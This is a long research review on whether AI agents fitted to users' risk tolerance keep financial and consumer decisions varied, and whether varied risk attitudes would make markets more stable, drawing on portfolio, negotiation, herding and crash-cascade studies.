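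Agents may drift from the risk tolerance they are given when they interact. In the second part of the foraging experiment, Okada and colleagues paired agents whose choices together determined where both would forage. The more cautious agent in each pair moved about 0.67 locations towards its partner on average, and the bolder one moved about 0.36. Some compromise makes sense when two agents share the result, but they no longer behaved as they had alone.

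Before using any of these methods, a developer could run each setting through a series of gambles and check that the switching points are distinct and in the right order. The series should include questions like the one about the two projects, to catch changes in judgement unrelated to risk. Reading the agent's explanations would not be enough, because in the auctions a risk-seeking persona raised the share of bidding plans with aggressive language from 6% to 66% but hardly changed the size of the bidding errors.

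## Do personalised agents keep their users' decisions different?

Personalised agents keep some of the differences between their users, but how much they keep depends on the task and on how researchers measure difference. In the closest test of risk tolerance, two clients with different profiles typically got portfolios with about half their money in the same products. None of the main studies compares the decisions of agents fitted to users' measured risk tolerance with the decisions those users make themselves.

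### How much portfolios overlap

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to advise 1,000 invented clients. Each profile gave details such as age, income, savings, debts and investment timeline, along with one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. The models divided each client's portfolio among 20 products, including index funds, government bonds and gold.

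The researchers compared every pair of portfolios using weighted Jaccard similarity:

similarity = sum of the smaller holdings / sum of the larger holdings

Suppose one client gets 60% in a share index fund and 40% in bonds, while another gets 30% in the fund, 50% in bonds and 20% in gold. The similarity is the sum of the smaller holdings in each product divided by the sum of the larger ones, which is (30 + 40 + 0) / (60 + 50 + 20), or about 0.54. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no product in common score 0.

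The table gives the average similarity between clients. It also gives the number of equal holdings that would spread a portfolio's money as widely as the model did, which is calculated using the same method as the effective number of agents.

| Model | Similarity, no web search | Similarity, with web search | Equal holdings, no web search | Equal holdings, with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
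| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.26 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.33 | 0.42 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | 0.42 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

Two clients have about 53% of their money in the same products at a similarity of 0.36, and about 60% at 0.43. An agent that gave everyone the same portfolio would score 1, so all four models adjusted their portfolios to the client.

Web search made every model's portfolios more diversified, but it also made the three newer models' portfolios more alike. Diversification may explain some of this similarity, because portfolios that each contain a little of everything overlap more. But GPT-4o's portfolios became much more diversified without becoming more alike, and GPT-5.4's became noticeably more alike with hardly any extra diversification. Ross and Lo suggest that searching drew the newer models towards the same current products.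 They had told the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, which are the same for every client. When they only allowed or encouraged searching, the model they tested almost never searched.

Real users would probably get more similar portfolios than these invented clients did, because real people cluster around moderate risk tolerance. Ross and Lo made the four levels of risk tolerance about equally common and kept details such as age and income almost unrelated, which helped them work out what affected the advice.

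Low similarity does not guarantee that clients' gains and losses will differ. The 20 products included one fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and another that tracks the whole stock market. If one client put everything into the first fund and another put everything into the second, their similarity would be 0, but they would gain and lose almost together. The measure also counts random differences between a model's answers as personalisation.

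Agents can also take different amounts of risk while favouring the same companies. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models thousands of requests that varied the user's risk tolerance, budget and other circumstances. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the recommendations were. The index is 0 when every product is recommended equally often and close to 1 when a few products dominate. It averaged 0.92, and Apple and Microsoft shares were favourites across the models. If a cautious user's agent buys $2,000 of Apple shares and a bold user's agent buys $8,000, both users lose money when Apple's share price falls.

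### Which client details matter

To find out which client details drove the advice, Ross and Lo fitted simpler statistical models that predicted each GPT model's allocations from the client profiles, then calculated how much each detail contributed to the predictions. For the amount in shares, risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the total contribution with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Other details mattered more for some products, such as whether a client was saving for education, which had the most influence on the use of tax-advantaged accounts.

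The models acted on what clients said about risk, which is partly good news for risk elicitation. Ross and Lo cite a 2025 study by Fieberg and colleagues, which tested 32 models and found that they responded appropriately to stated risk tolerance. But Ross and Lo consider the advice unsuitable, because it depends heavily on clients' willingness to take risks and neglects their ability to bear losses. Two aggressive investors, one with large savings and one with large debts, could get advice to hold nearly the same amount in shares.

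GPT-4o relied most on risk tolerance and also produced the least similar portfolios. An agent can therefore give its users varied portfolios while ignoring most of the information it has about them. The differences between those portfolios are then only as accurate as the users' answers to the risk-tolerance question.

Human advisers respond much less to their clients' characteristics. Foerster and colleagues' 2017 study used records from more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and 800,000 clients. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in shares on average, compared with 80% for the most risk-tolerant. Clients' recorded characteristics explained only 12% of the variation in these holdings. These results are compatible because clients with the same risk tolerance often held very different amounts, and because 52% of clients in the study's 2014 version chose "moderate" as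 their risk tolerance.

The adviser's identity alone explained 22% of the variation, and adding it to the client characteristics raised the total explained from 12% to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the proportion invested in shares by 20 percentage points, about as much as raising a client's risk tolerance from "low to moderate" to "high".

Advisers influenced their clients' portfolios directly. Because cautious clients might simply choose cautious advisers, the researchers tested this by following clients who had to change advisers when theirs died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards those of the new adviser's clients.

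The median adviser in the main sample had only 24 clients, whereas the taste of a single AI model would affect everybody.

The 12% figure indicates how much variety could disappear. If the model adjusted portfolios to clients' recorded characteristics exactly as the human advisers did, and added no other differences, the spread of shareholdings would fall to √0.12, or about 35%, of its original size. To keep the original spread, the model would have to respond to those characteristics almost three times as strongly. It might, because language models seem to respond more strongly to risk preferences than human advisers do. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Rumpf and colleagues that found a large difference of this kind, though the models' recommendations also contained a lot of randomness.

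### What users leave out

A developer can't count on users to mention their risk tolerance. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to describe their finances and then request advice on spending and investing, and kept the 952 responses that passed quality checks. The investment requests averaged 27 words, and only 40% mentioned risk preferences. For the other 60%, a model would have to infer the user's attitude to risk from other details or use its default.

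The researchers used these requests to simulate 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. On average, the model recommended holding about 65% of savings in shares, with less after about age 45. Almost everyone in the simulation owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, whereas real people differ more in whether they invest at all. Following the advice would improve most people's finances by the standards of economic theory, but it would also remove some of the differences between them.

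GPT-5.2 added much of the same advice to different people's plans. Only 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money readily available, but the subject came up in 84% of the model's answers. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 3.5% of requests and 59% of answers.

Some differences between groups remained. The model recommended more shares for requests written by men or by people with more financial knowledge. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the simulation used only men's requests than when it used only women's.

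To find the source of the gender gap, the researchers took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in diversified shareholdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third came from the label alone. A model that uses gender as a clue to risk tolerance may produce a realistic difference between the average man and the average woman, but it will make a risk-tolerant woman's portfolio too cautious. Asking her directly about risk could correct this.

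The simulation cannot show whether a cautious person would keep a more cautious portfolio than other people over time, because each year the researchers gave every simulated person a request from a randomly chosen respondent of similar age, income and employment status. The range of recommended shareholdings they plot at each age therefore reflects both different respondents' wishes and randomness in the model's answers.

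Spreading users across different companies' models may not restore much variety, because the main results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. Human advisers differed considerably from one another.

What users write could also make their agents act together. When a request mentioned economic uncertainty, GPT-5.2 recommended saving more and holding fewer shares. In a crisis, many users would probably mention the same worry at once, and agents that followed this pattern would all sell shares.

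### Agents' tastes and people's own

Unlike the investment studies, experiments on films, books and social media let us compare an agent's choices with its user's own. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, started with 110,000 pages that 1,000 Americans had followed on Facebook. They repeatedly showed GPT-4o two pages that the same person followed and asked which one it would recommend. They gave a generic agent no information about the person, and gave a personalised agent the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a short personality summary written from their posts.

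The researchers scored choices as more distinctive if fewer people followed the chosen pages. For comparison, they picked one page at random from each pair. The generic agent's choices were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the random picks, and the personalised agent's were 0.08 less distinctive. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person at the 50th percentile for distinctiveness would fall to about the 42nd with the generic agent and the 47th with the personalised one.

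The effects may be small because the agents could choose only pages that the person already liked. They also don't show that the agents were more conventional than people would have been, because someone choosing between two favourite pages might also pick the more popular one more than half the time.

The personalised agent also reduced each person's range of topics by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. This could give each user less variety while making users more different from each other, for example if one person's agent chooses only horror films and another's chooses only romances.

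In a second experiment, 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from each of three lists (150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts). Agents running on GPT-5 mini then chose the same number for them. The personalised agents had a 20-line summary of their user, drawn from that person's past ChatGPT conversations. This time, the generic agents' choices were 2.20 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, but the personalised agents' choices were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive.

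The experiment shows that personalised agents avoided the obvious choices, but not that they chose differently from each other. The researchers measured how popular each item was in the outside world, not how many agents chose it, so if all 348 agents had picked the same obscure film, every one of them would have scored highly. Applying Ross and Lo's similarity measure to the same data could show whether the agents' choices differed.

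Matz and colleagues found that people with unusual tastes mostly did not get agents with unusual tastes. Agents matched their users better in this respect when they had seen the users' actual choices in the same area, such as films they had picked, especially if the agent chose all its items at once. This fits the evidence that questions about risk work best when they concern the area in which the agent will act. But agents given this information also made less distinctive and less diverse choices overall than agents given the summaries of ChatGPT conversations.

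### Same goal, different instructions

Agents can also differ because some users are better at instructing them. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by having people write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota. Each person wrote one set for buying the car and one for selling it. Without a deal, the seller could trade in the car for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were negotiating over how to divide the $4,000 difference. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of that money.

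Participants earned a larger bonus when their agents won more of the money, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked. The agents received no information about their users' personalities or backgrounds. In a comparison experiment, people negotiated over the same car themselves.

The results for AI agents were at least as spread out as those for people. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, reports 16.5% higher variance with agents, or a standard deviation about 8% higher. Part of the difference probably reflects a social norm. According to eLLMo, about 35% of deals between people split the money equally, compared with 14% of deals between agents. People who feel obliged to split the money equally will agree on similar prices even if their personalities are very different.

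Differences between individual users accounted for 73% of the variation among the agents, according to notes that Bronevetsky (2026) posted on a talk Imas gave about the experiment. The wording of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, while measured characteristics such as personality and negotiating experience explained only about 17%.

This is the strongest evidence that agents on one model can behave differently for different people, but it does little to show whether they can reflect different attitudes to risk. Imas and colleagues deliberately gave everyone the same goal, and note that differences in risk aversion should not affect the results. Someone whose agent sold the car for $18,500 wanted as much money as someone whose agent got $21,000. Users who lack what the researchers call "machine fluency", the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal, get different results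 from other users, but those results don't suit them any better.

Differences in users' skill at writing instructions would be harder to detect than random error in a questionnaire, because users who write poor instructions would probably do so again in a retest.

The experiment also showed that delegation can reverse differences between groups. Gender affected the results both when people negotiated and when agents did, but in opposite directions. Someone who measured only the size of the gap could wrongly conclude that the agents had preserved it.

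Bronevetsky's notes suggest that the spread could shrink if developers train models to negotiate, because the agents would then depend less on how well users explain their strategy. It could grow if users had different goals.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them in an office marketplace with real goods. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, while others asked them to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or, after the researchers allowed for other differences, on prices.

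The prices sellers asked for seem to have mattered more than their negotiating style. Goods from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more on average, almost entirely because those sellers had asked for higher prices in their interviews. The same item also sold for about $2.70 more when the seller's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the smaller Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest effect of style. Participants in the car experiment wrote and tested detailed strategies, which gave them more ways to influence their agents than a short request to be tough.

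### Why the results differ

The studies gave agents very different information and compared their choices with different things.

| Study | What the agent or adviser knew | Compared with | Tests risk tolerance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ross and Lo | A full profile with one of four risk levels | Portfolios for other invented clients | Yes |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | A short request in the user's own words | Advice for other groups of users | Only where users mentioned it |
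| Matz and colleagues, Facebook | Ten followed pages and a summary of posts | Random picks from the user's own pages | No |
| Matz and colleagues, films, books and podcasts | A summary of ChatGPT conversations | The user's own choices | No |
| Imas and colleagues | A negotiating strategy | Negotiations between people | No, everyone had the same goal |
| Foerster and colleagues | A client form and personal contact | Portfolios of other clients | Yes, with human advisers |

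Agents have more reason to differ on some tasks than on others. Much financial advice suits almost everyone, such as keeping an emergency fund and avoiding large bets on one company, so a good adviser will give many clients similar plans. No film suits almost everyone in this way. An agent that knows nothing about its user can only guess what most people like, and even a short summary of the user gives it a reason to choose something else. In the car negotiation, any price between $18,000 and $22,000 was possible, so a better strategy could change the price considerably.

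Information helps keep users' decisions different only if it differs between users and the agent acts on it. A single risk label strongly affected the portfolios in Ross and Lo's experiment, while web search gave the agents more to read and made most of them more alike.

The measures can also give conflicting results for the same agents. Suppose one user's agent keeps 80% of savings in shares and 20% in cash, and another's keeps 20% in shares and 80% in cash. Their similarity on Ross and Lo's measure is 0.25, lower than the average for any of the four models. But if both agents follow Merton's formula with the same beliefs, their trades will be perfectly correlated.

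None of these studies gave all the agents the same news and recorded which ones changed their decisions. Nor did any pair a person's measured risk tolerance with both the agent's choices and the person's own. An experiment could do both by offering people a series of paid bets with gradually changing odds. The researchers would give the same bets to two agents for each person, one with the default risk attitude and one fitted to that person. If 20% of people accepted a bet after the odds improved, compared with 90% of default agents and 50% of fitted ones, elicitation would have removed more than half of the extra bunching caused by delegation. The researchers would also need to check that the fitted agents switched at the same odds as their users.

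## Would varied risk attitudes make the whole system more stable?

Varied risk attitudes would stop some market falls from spreading but make others worse. The outcome depends mostly on how far each round of selling lowers the price, which depends on whether anyone is willing to buy. To see why, suppose elicitation works perfectly, so every agent has exactly its user's tolerance for risk.

### How selling spreads

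Imagine five equal groups of users. Their agents sell all their shares once the price has fallen by 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% from its starting level, depending on the group. Each group's selling lowers the price by another 6 points, where a point is 1% of the starting price. Bad news then causes an initial fall of 8%:

1. The most cautious group has a limit of 5%, so its agents sell. The price is now 14% below its starting level.
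2. The group with a limit of 10% sells, which takes the fall to 20%.
3. The groups with limits of 15% and 20% sell together, which takes it to 32%.
4. The boldest group sells, and the price ends 38% down.

If every agent had the average limit of 15%, none would have sold and the price would have stayed down 8%. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the initial fall and the price impact of each group.

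| Initial fall | Price impact per group | Every limit at 15% | Limits from 5% to 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 1 point | Nobody sells, 8% down | One group sells, 9% down |
| 8% | 6 points | Nobody sells, 8% down | Everyone sells, 38% down |
| 16% | 1 point | Everyone sells, 21% down | Three groups sell, 19% down |
| 16% | 6 points | Everyone sells, 46% down | Everyone sells, 46% down |

Variety makes the final fall smaller only in the third row, where the initial fall is large enough to reach the shared limit but each group's selling has little effect on the price.

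A formula gives the general rule. If there are many groups with evenly spaced limits, each extra point of decline triggers selling that lowers the price by impact/gap points, where the gap is the distance between neighbouring limits. That decline triggers more selling, and so on. Once the price is within the range of limits, adding up the rounds gives:

total decline per extra point = 1 / (1 − impact / gap)

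With a gap of 5 points, each extra point of bad news lowers the price by 1.25 points if the impact is 1, and by 2.5 points if the impact is 3. If the impact is as large as the gap, the selling continues until nobody has any shares left.

Real users would form groups of unequal size. Suppose the price initially falls 10% and would fall another 15 percentage points if everyone sold. With five equal groups, 60% of users sell and the price ends 19% down. If users are divided among the five limits in the same proportions as the German survey answers, 97% sell and the price ends 24.5% down, because the middle group is so large that its selling alone pushes the price past the next limit. After a milder initial fall of 8%, though, only 10% of users would sell with the German proportions, compared with 40% with equal groups.

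Chains like this can form outside finance too, wherever one user's exit makes things worse for those who stay. If an insurer has fixed costs to cover, every household that drops its policy raises the price for the rest. The boldest households would leave first, and the higher price could then drive out slightly less bold ones.

### Who buys when cautious agents sell?

The agents described so far only sell. But an agent that follows Merton's formula buys after a price fall if its forecast of future returns has not changed, because shares now make up too little of its user's savings. After a 20% fall, an agent that aims to keep 39% of savings in shares would buy additional shares worth about 5% of the user's original savings.

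Borrowing reverses this. If a very bold user's agent has borrowed to hold shares worth 154% of savings, the same fall reduces those savings by 31% but leaves the debt unchanged. To return to its 154% target, the agent must sell shares worth about 17% of the original savings. A highly risk-tolerant agent therefore buys in a crash only if it hasn't borrowed too much.

Bold agents can cushion a fall in prices if they don't borrow. Suppose there are three equal groups with γ values of 2, 4 and 8, and the most cautious users (γ = 8) all retire and sell their shares, worth 19% of their savings. The other agents will buy those shares only if the price falls enough to raise their expected return. For each extra percentage point of return, the boldest agents add shares worth 15.4% of their users' savings and the middle group adds 7.7%. Together they will buy everything on sale if the expected return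 rises by about 0.8 points. If both remaining groups had γ = 4, it would have to rise by 1.25 points, so the price would have to fall further.

These purchases depend on the buyers' beliefs. If bad news lowers the agents' shared estimate of the shares' value by as much as the price has fallen, the shares are no better value than before, so even bold agents have no reason to buy more. If the estimate falls further than the price, the bold agents sell most because they hold most. In Ross and colleagues' market experiment, agents that all read the same misleading comments often sold a share that was already underpriced. In the table above, losing the buyers could raise an impact of 1 point per group to 6.

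Bold users also lose the most in a crash, which leaves them with less money to buy shares. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) notes that shifts in wealth between investors can make a market more risk averse overall, even if nobody's attitude changes. In the example with γ values of 2, 4 and 8, a 40% fall in share prices costs the bold users 31% of their savings and the cautious ones 8%. The agents then want to hold 42% of the group's total savings in shares, down from 45%. This percentage would not change if everyone had the same γ.

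### When everyone becomes cautious at once

People's risk attitudes can change together, and the clearest evidence is from the 2008 financial crisis. Guiso and his co-authors had 666 customers of an Italian bank, first surveyed in 2007, interviewed again in June 2009. Both times, the customers chose between a sure sum and an even chance of €10,000 or nothing. The sure sum they valued as much as the gamble fell from about €4,000 to €2,500.

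Under the utility formula used for Thoma's lottery, that is a rise in γ from about 0.24 to 0.5. An agent prefers a sure £100 to an even chance of £300 once γ exceeds about 0.37, so one fitted to a typical customer would have gambled in 2007 but taken the £100 in 2009. The proportion of customers who wanted no financial risk rose from 16% to 43%.

The answers were about imaginary money, but they were related to what people did with their real investments. Customers whose risk aversion had risen were four times as likely as the others to sell their shares at the worst point of the crisis. Lost wealth cannot fully explain the change, because even customers who had lost nothing became more cautious. Fear of losing a job cannot fully explain it either, because retired people and public employees changed as much as everyone else.

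The researchers suspected that fear in general had caused the change among the bank's customers. They showed students five minutes of a violent horror film, which raised the premium the students demanded for taking a gamble by 27%. The film affected only those who disliked horror films. The experiment shows that fear can cause a change of this size, but not that it did so among the bank's customers.

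Other studies found smaller changes or none. Guiso and colleagues discuss a survey of an online broker's customers in England, who took less risk between September 2008 and March 2009 although their measured risk attitudes stayed the same. They suggest that the survey began too far into the crisis to capture the change. *Individual investor perceptions and behavior during the financial crisis* combined monthly surveys with trading records and found that investors' risk tolerance fell during the worst months and later recovered. Their return expectations changed more, so changes in beliefs may matter more in a crash than changes in risk attitudes.

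In the research reviewed by Luo, Reich and Mußhoff (2023) in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes*, economic crises fairly consistently make people more cautious, but natural disasters and the pandemic have had mixed effects. Their own study found little overall change among rural households in Thailand, although people working outside farming became less willing to take risks. In one pandemic study, people became more cautious by their own description but took more risk in a paid lottery. A developer who re-measured users during such a crisis could therefore make every agent more cautious or every agent bolder, depending on the test.

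Asking users about their risk attitudes often would pass any common change on to all the agents, along with users' shared reactions to recent returns. Fear can also restart a chain of selling that had stopped. In the first row of the cascade table, one group sells and the price settles 9% down, just short of the next limit. If alarmed users then lower all their limits by 5 points, two more groups sell.

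Asking users at different times would again spread the sales out. A developer could also subtract the average change across all users from each new answer, so that an agent responded only to changes specific to its user. But if users really had become less willing to take risks, every agent would take too much risk. Capponi and colleagues describe an adviser that holds fewer shares from the start if it knows that a client becomes more cautious after losses. It would then have less to sell in a crash, but the client would give up some expected return in normal times.

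### Simulated markets

In *Bridging Semantics and Utilities*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that combined shared beliefs with individual risk settings. They divided ordinary investors into three types: those who look for cheap shares, those who follow price trends and those who react to short-term news and sentiment. A language model interpreted the news once a day for each type. Each agent received its type's interpretation with a small private error, and a formula containing the agent's own risk setting determined its trade. This design closely resembles the earlier suggestion of keeping the risk setting outside the model.

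More cautious risk settings always led to smaller trades, as intended, but the settings did not keep the simulated market close to the real one. With 1,000 agents, the simulated price index rose by 42% over the first quarter of 2025, while the real Chinese share index it was meant to track fell by 2.6%. The simulated index rose by only 7.4% in another version, where the agents used the same trading formulas but formed their views from numerical indicators instead of a language model's reading of the news. The difference probably comes mainly from what the agents believed, because both versions drew risk settings from the same range.

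When the researchers removed individual differences, the simulated index tracked the real one less closely, and its typical error rose from 16.9 to 25.4 points on a scale that starts at 1,000. Removing the differences between market roles raised the error to 51.3. These tests measured realism rather than crash risk, and the individual differences they removed included private errors as well as risk settings.

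*Emergence from Emergence* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that fitted agents can benefit their users as a group. The researchers trained a single neural network to trade for investors who differed in risk aversion, patience and access to information. When the network received each investor's risk aversion as an input, the investors' total utility averaged 1,017. When the researchers withheld it, the total fell to 799. This resembles a comparison between agents with and without elicitation, although a network may also perform badly because an input it relied on is missing.

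It is less clear whether variety made prices more stable. When all investors had the same risk aversion, patience and access to information, kurtosis, a measure of extreme price movements, rose from 8.7 to 12.9 (it is 7.8 in real data). But by another measure, based only on the largest movements, such movements became slightly rarer. The researchers also adjusted every price series to have the same overall volatility, so their results cannot show which market was calmer. And they rewarded agents for keeping the price near the share's true value, which made a long-lasting shared mistake less likely.

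### Do AI users and agents already herd?

ChatGPT outages offer a rare test with real investors. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses 21 complete outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 as natural experiments. It compares trading in 2,340 companies' shares during each outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

During ChatGPT outages, small investors made about 6% fewer trades and share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at other times. Volatility was 9% lower overall, and the part shared across the market was 27.5% lower. Small investors also traded against overnight price changes several times as strongly as usual, buying after falls and selling after rises. This suggests that when ChatGPT is available, fewer small investors cushion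 a fall by buying.

The study had no data on individual accounts or on what investors asked ChatGPT, so it could not show that ChatGPT's users were the ones trading alike. The overall imbalance between small investors' buying and selling did not change significantly, and some of the drop in volatility may simply reflect less trading. ChatGPT advised these investors but did not trade for them. The results cannot show whether its advice gave them the same beliefs or the same level of caution.

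Laboratory results suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment originally run with finance professionals. Participants traded an asset that might be worth 0, 50 or 100. Some received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and everyone could see previous trades. The AI agents fully followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals, and never copied the crowd.

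That independence cost the agents money. In one case, the asset's price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Given those trades, an agent with a bad signal should have valued the asset at 83 and bought it. Instead, it ignored them, valued the asset at 30 and sold. When the researchers guided the agents towards the most profitable decisions, the agents followed the crowd 47% of the time and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0.

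Agreement is therefore not always a problem. If other people's trades contain good information, agents that use it will act more alike, and the price will more quickly reflect what traders know. A developer who tried to reduce every kind of correlation would also remove this benefit. The four models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may use other people's trades without being told to.

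AI agents follow crowds much more readily in other settings. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents on 13 models recommended songs from a list of 48, based on titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with its own age, background and favourite kinds of music. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received, and this shifted their choices away from those of agents that couldn't. The average effect was about nine times as large as in a similar experiment with people, or four times as large when popular songs also appeared at the top of the list.

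Different tastes did not prevent these cascades. The choices of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents deciding independently did. More capable models were less easily swayed. When popular songs were at the top of the list, GPT-5 strayed from its independent choices about as much as people did. The personas did not vary in risk tolerance. A cautious agent might even be more likely to follow the crowd if it treats popularity as a sign of safety.

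The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. The traders had a private signal of known accuracy, and the price rose as others bought, which made copying less attractive. People recommending songs faced no price that rose with a song's popularity. Delegated agents that choose restaurants or products by their ratings are in a situation closer to the song experiment than to the market.

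Personas can still make agents' opinions more varied. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions on subjects such as social norms and economic systems. Giving a model a one-sentence occupation produced most of the extra variety that a long biography did. Adding age, race and location brought no consistent improvement. Simpler alternatives, such as assigning the model an "analytical and cautious" personality, each added less than half as much variety as an occupation.

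A cautious label alone may therefore do little to vary what agents think or to correct a mistake they share. Yao measured only how much opinions varied, so agents told their users' occupations might disagree more with each other without being any closer to their users' actual views.

### What financial authorities say

Central banks consider correlated AI behaviour a real possibility but are still working out how serious it is. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) predicts that risks from AI will grow, perhaps quickly, as financial firms adopt more advanced systems. The committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

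A few days later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee to reject its accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank is working with other countries' authorities to find out how AI agents might affect trading. Its tests will focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse.

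The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, proposed 12 practices for adopting AI in June 2026. They cover how firms govern AI, manage it over its lifetime, protect it from attack and deal with outside suppliers (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). The practices are now final, according to the FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*.

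The June report also warned that relying on a few suppliers and on shared models and data could lead institutions to behave similarly and deepen a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Per-user risk settings would leave those shared models and data in place. The FSB's practices are written for financial institutions, so they may not apply to a general-purpose assistant that manages its users' savings.

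### When a user's risk tolerance harms others

An agent that exactly matches its user's risk attitude will be reckless if the user is. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that such agents could seriously harm other people and leave nobody clearly responsible. Gambling with savings mostly risks the user's own money, but an agent that keeps sending out a delivery van with worn brakes puts strangers at risk.

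Extreme caution can also hurt others. If agents empty their users' bank accounts at the first rumour of trouble, they can cause the bank run that the users feared.

Developers can limit the risk attitudes they allow, but the limits make agents more alike. In the earlier yes-or-no decisions, each agent accepts a bet once the shared estimate of the chance of winning reaches its threshold, which is between 0.50 and 0.80. If a developer raised every threshold below 0.60 to 0.60, a third of users would have a threshold of exactly 0.60, and a rise in the estimate from 0.59 to 0.61 would make 37% of agents switch at once. Without the limit, only 7% would switch.

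A limit can also remove the agents most willing to buy in a crash. If the developer in the example with retiring users required a γ of at least 4, the boldest third would become no bolder than the middle group. The expected return would then have to rise by 1.25 points instead of 0.8 before other agents bought the retirees' shares. A limit on borrowing would be better for stability, because it prevents forced sales without stopping bold users from investing their own money. To protect strangers, a developer could restrict only the actions that endanger them, such as using an unsafe van, and let users decide how much risk to bear themselves.

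### Other ways to make agents less correlated

Other remedies address different causes of correlation.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted risk settings | A shared default risk attitude | Shared beliefs remain |
| Different models | Mistakes specific to one model | Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes |
| Different information | Reliance on the same news | Agents may act on worse information |
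| Random thresholds | A shared cut-off for decisions | Agents fit their users less well |
| Random timing | Many agents acting at the same moment | Some users act too late |
| Exposure limits | None, but they reduce the damage | Users have less choice |

Random thresholds are the most direct alternative to elicitation. If a developer spread thresholds evenly between 0.50 and 0.80 at random, the agents would switch at as many different points as if the same thresholds came from users' real preferences. Asking users about risk is therefore useful because it makes the agents suit their users, not because it adds stability. If asking is impractical, a developer could draw a new random threshold for each decision, so that no user was permanently stuck with a poor fit.

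Random timing works even if all agents reach the same decision. If a million agents decide to sell and each waits a random number of days up to ten, about 100,000 will sell each day. Buyers then have time to respond, and the agents have time to discover whether the news that prompted the sale was false. If the news is true, however, users whose agents wait longest may get the worst price, so a developer competing for customers would be tempted to let its own agents go first.

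Of the remedies in the table, only different models and different information make agents' beliefs less alike. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, differences between agents can make it harder for a problem to spread from one agent to another, but they do not reduce the damage from a shock that hits all the agents together. Reducing that damage requires preventing the shock or making the agents less dependent on one shared model. Nagaraj and Lee also find that when harm can spread, each party spends too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others. A single company therefore has little reason to pay for a second model to make the system safer, which is an argument for regulation.

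Users can give their agents different information, because they may know things about their employer, industry or town that no shared news source reports. Hansen and Lee's traders acted differently from one another partly because they had received different signals. But users' private information may be wrong, and an agent would have to judge how much weight to give it.

Exposure limits reduce the consequences of correlation without making agents less correlated. In the cascade that ended with a 38% fall, each group's selling lowered the price by 6 points. If agents could hold only half as many shares, each group's selling might lower it by about 3 points. Two groups would then sell instead of five, and the price would end 14% down. Such a limit works whether the agents share a belief, a risk attitude or a sudden fear, and nobody has to know in advance which of these will cause trouble. But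 bold users miss some of the gains they were willing to take risks for, even in years when nothing goes wrong.
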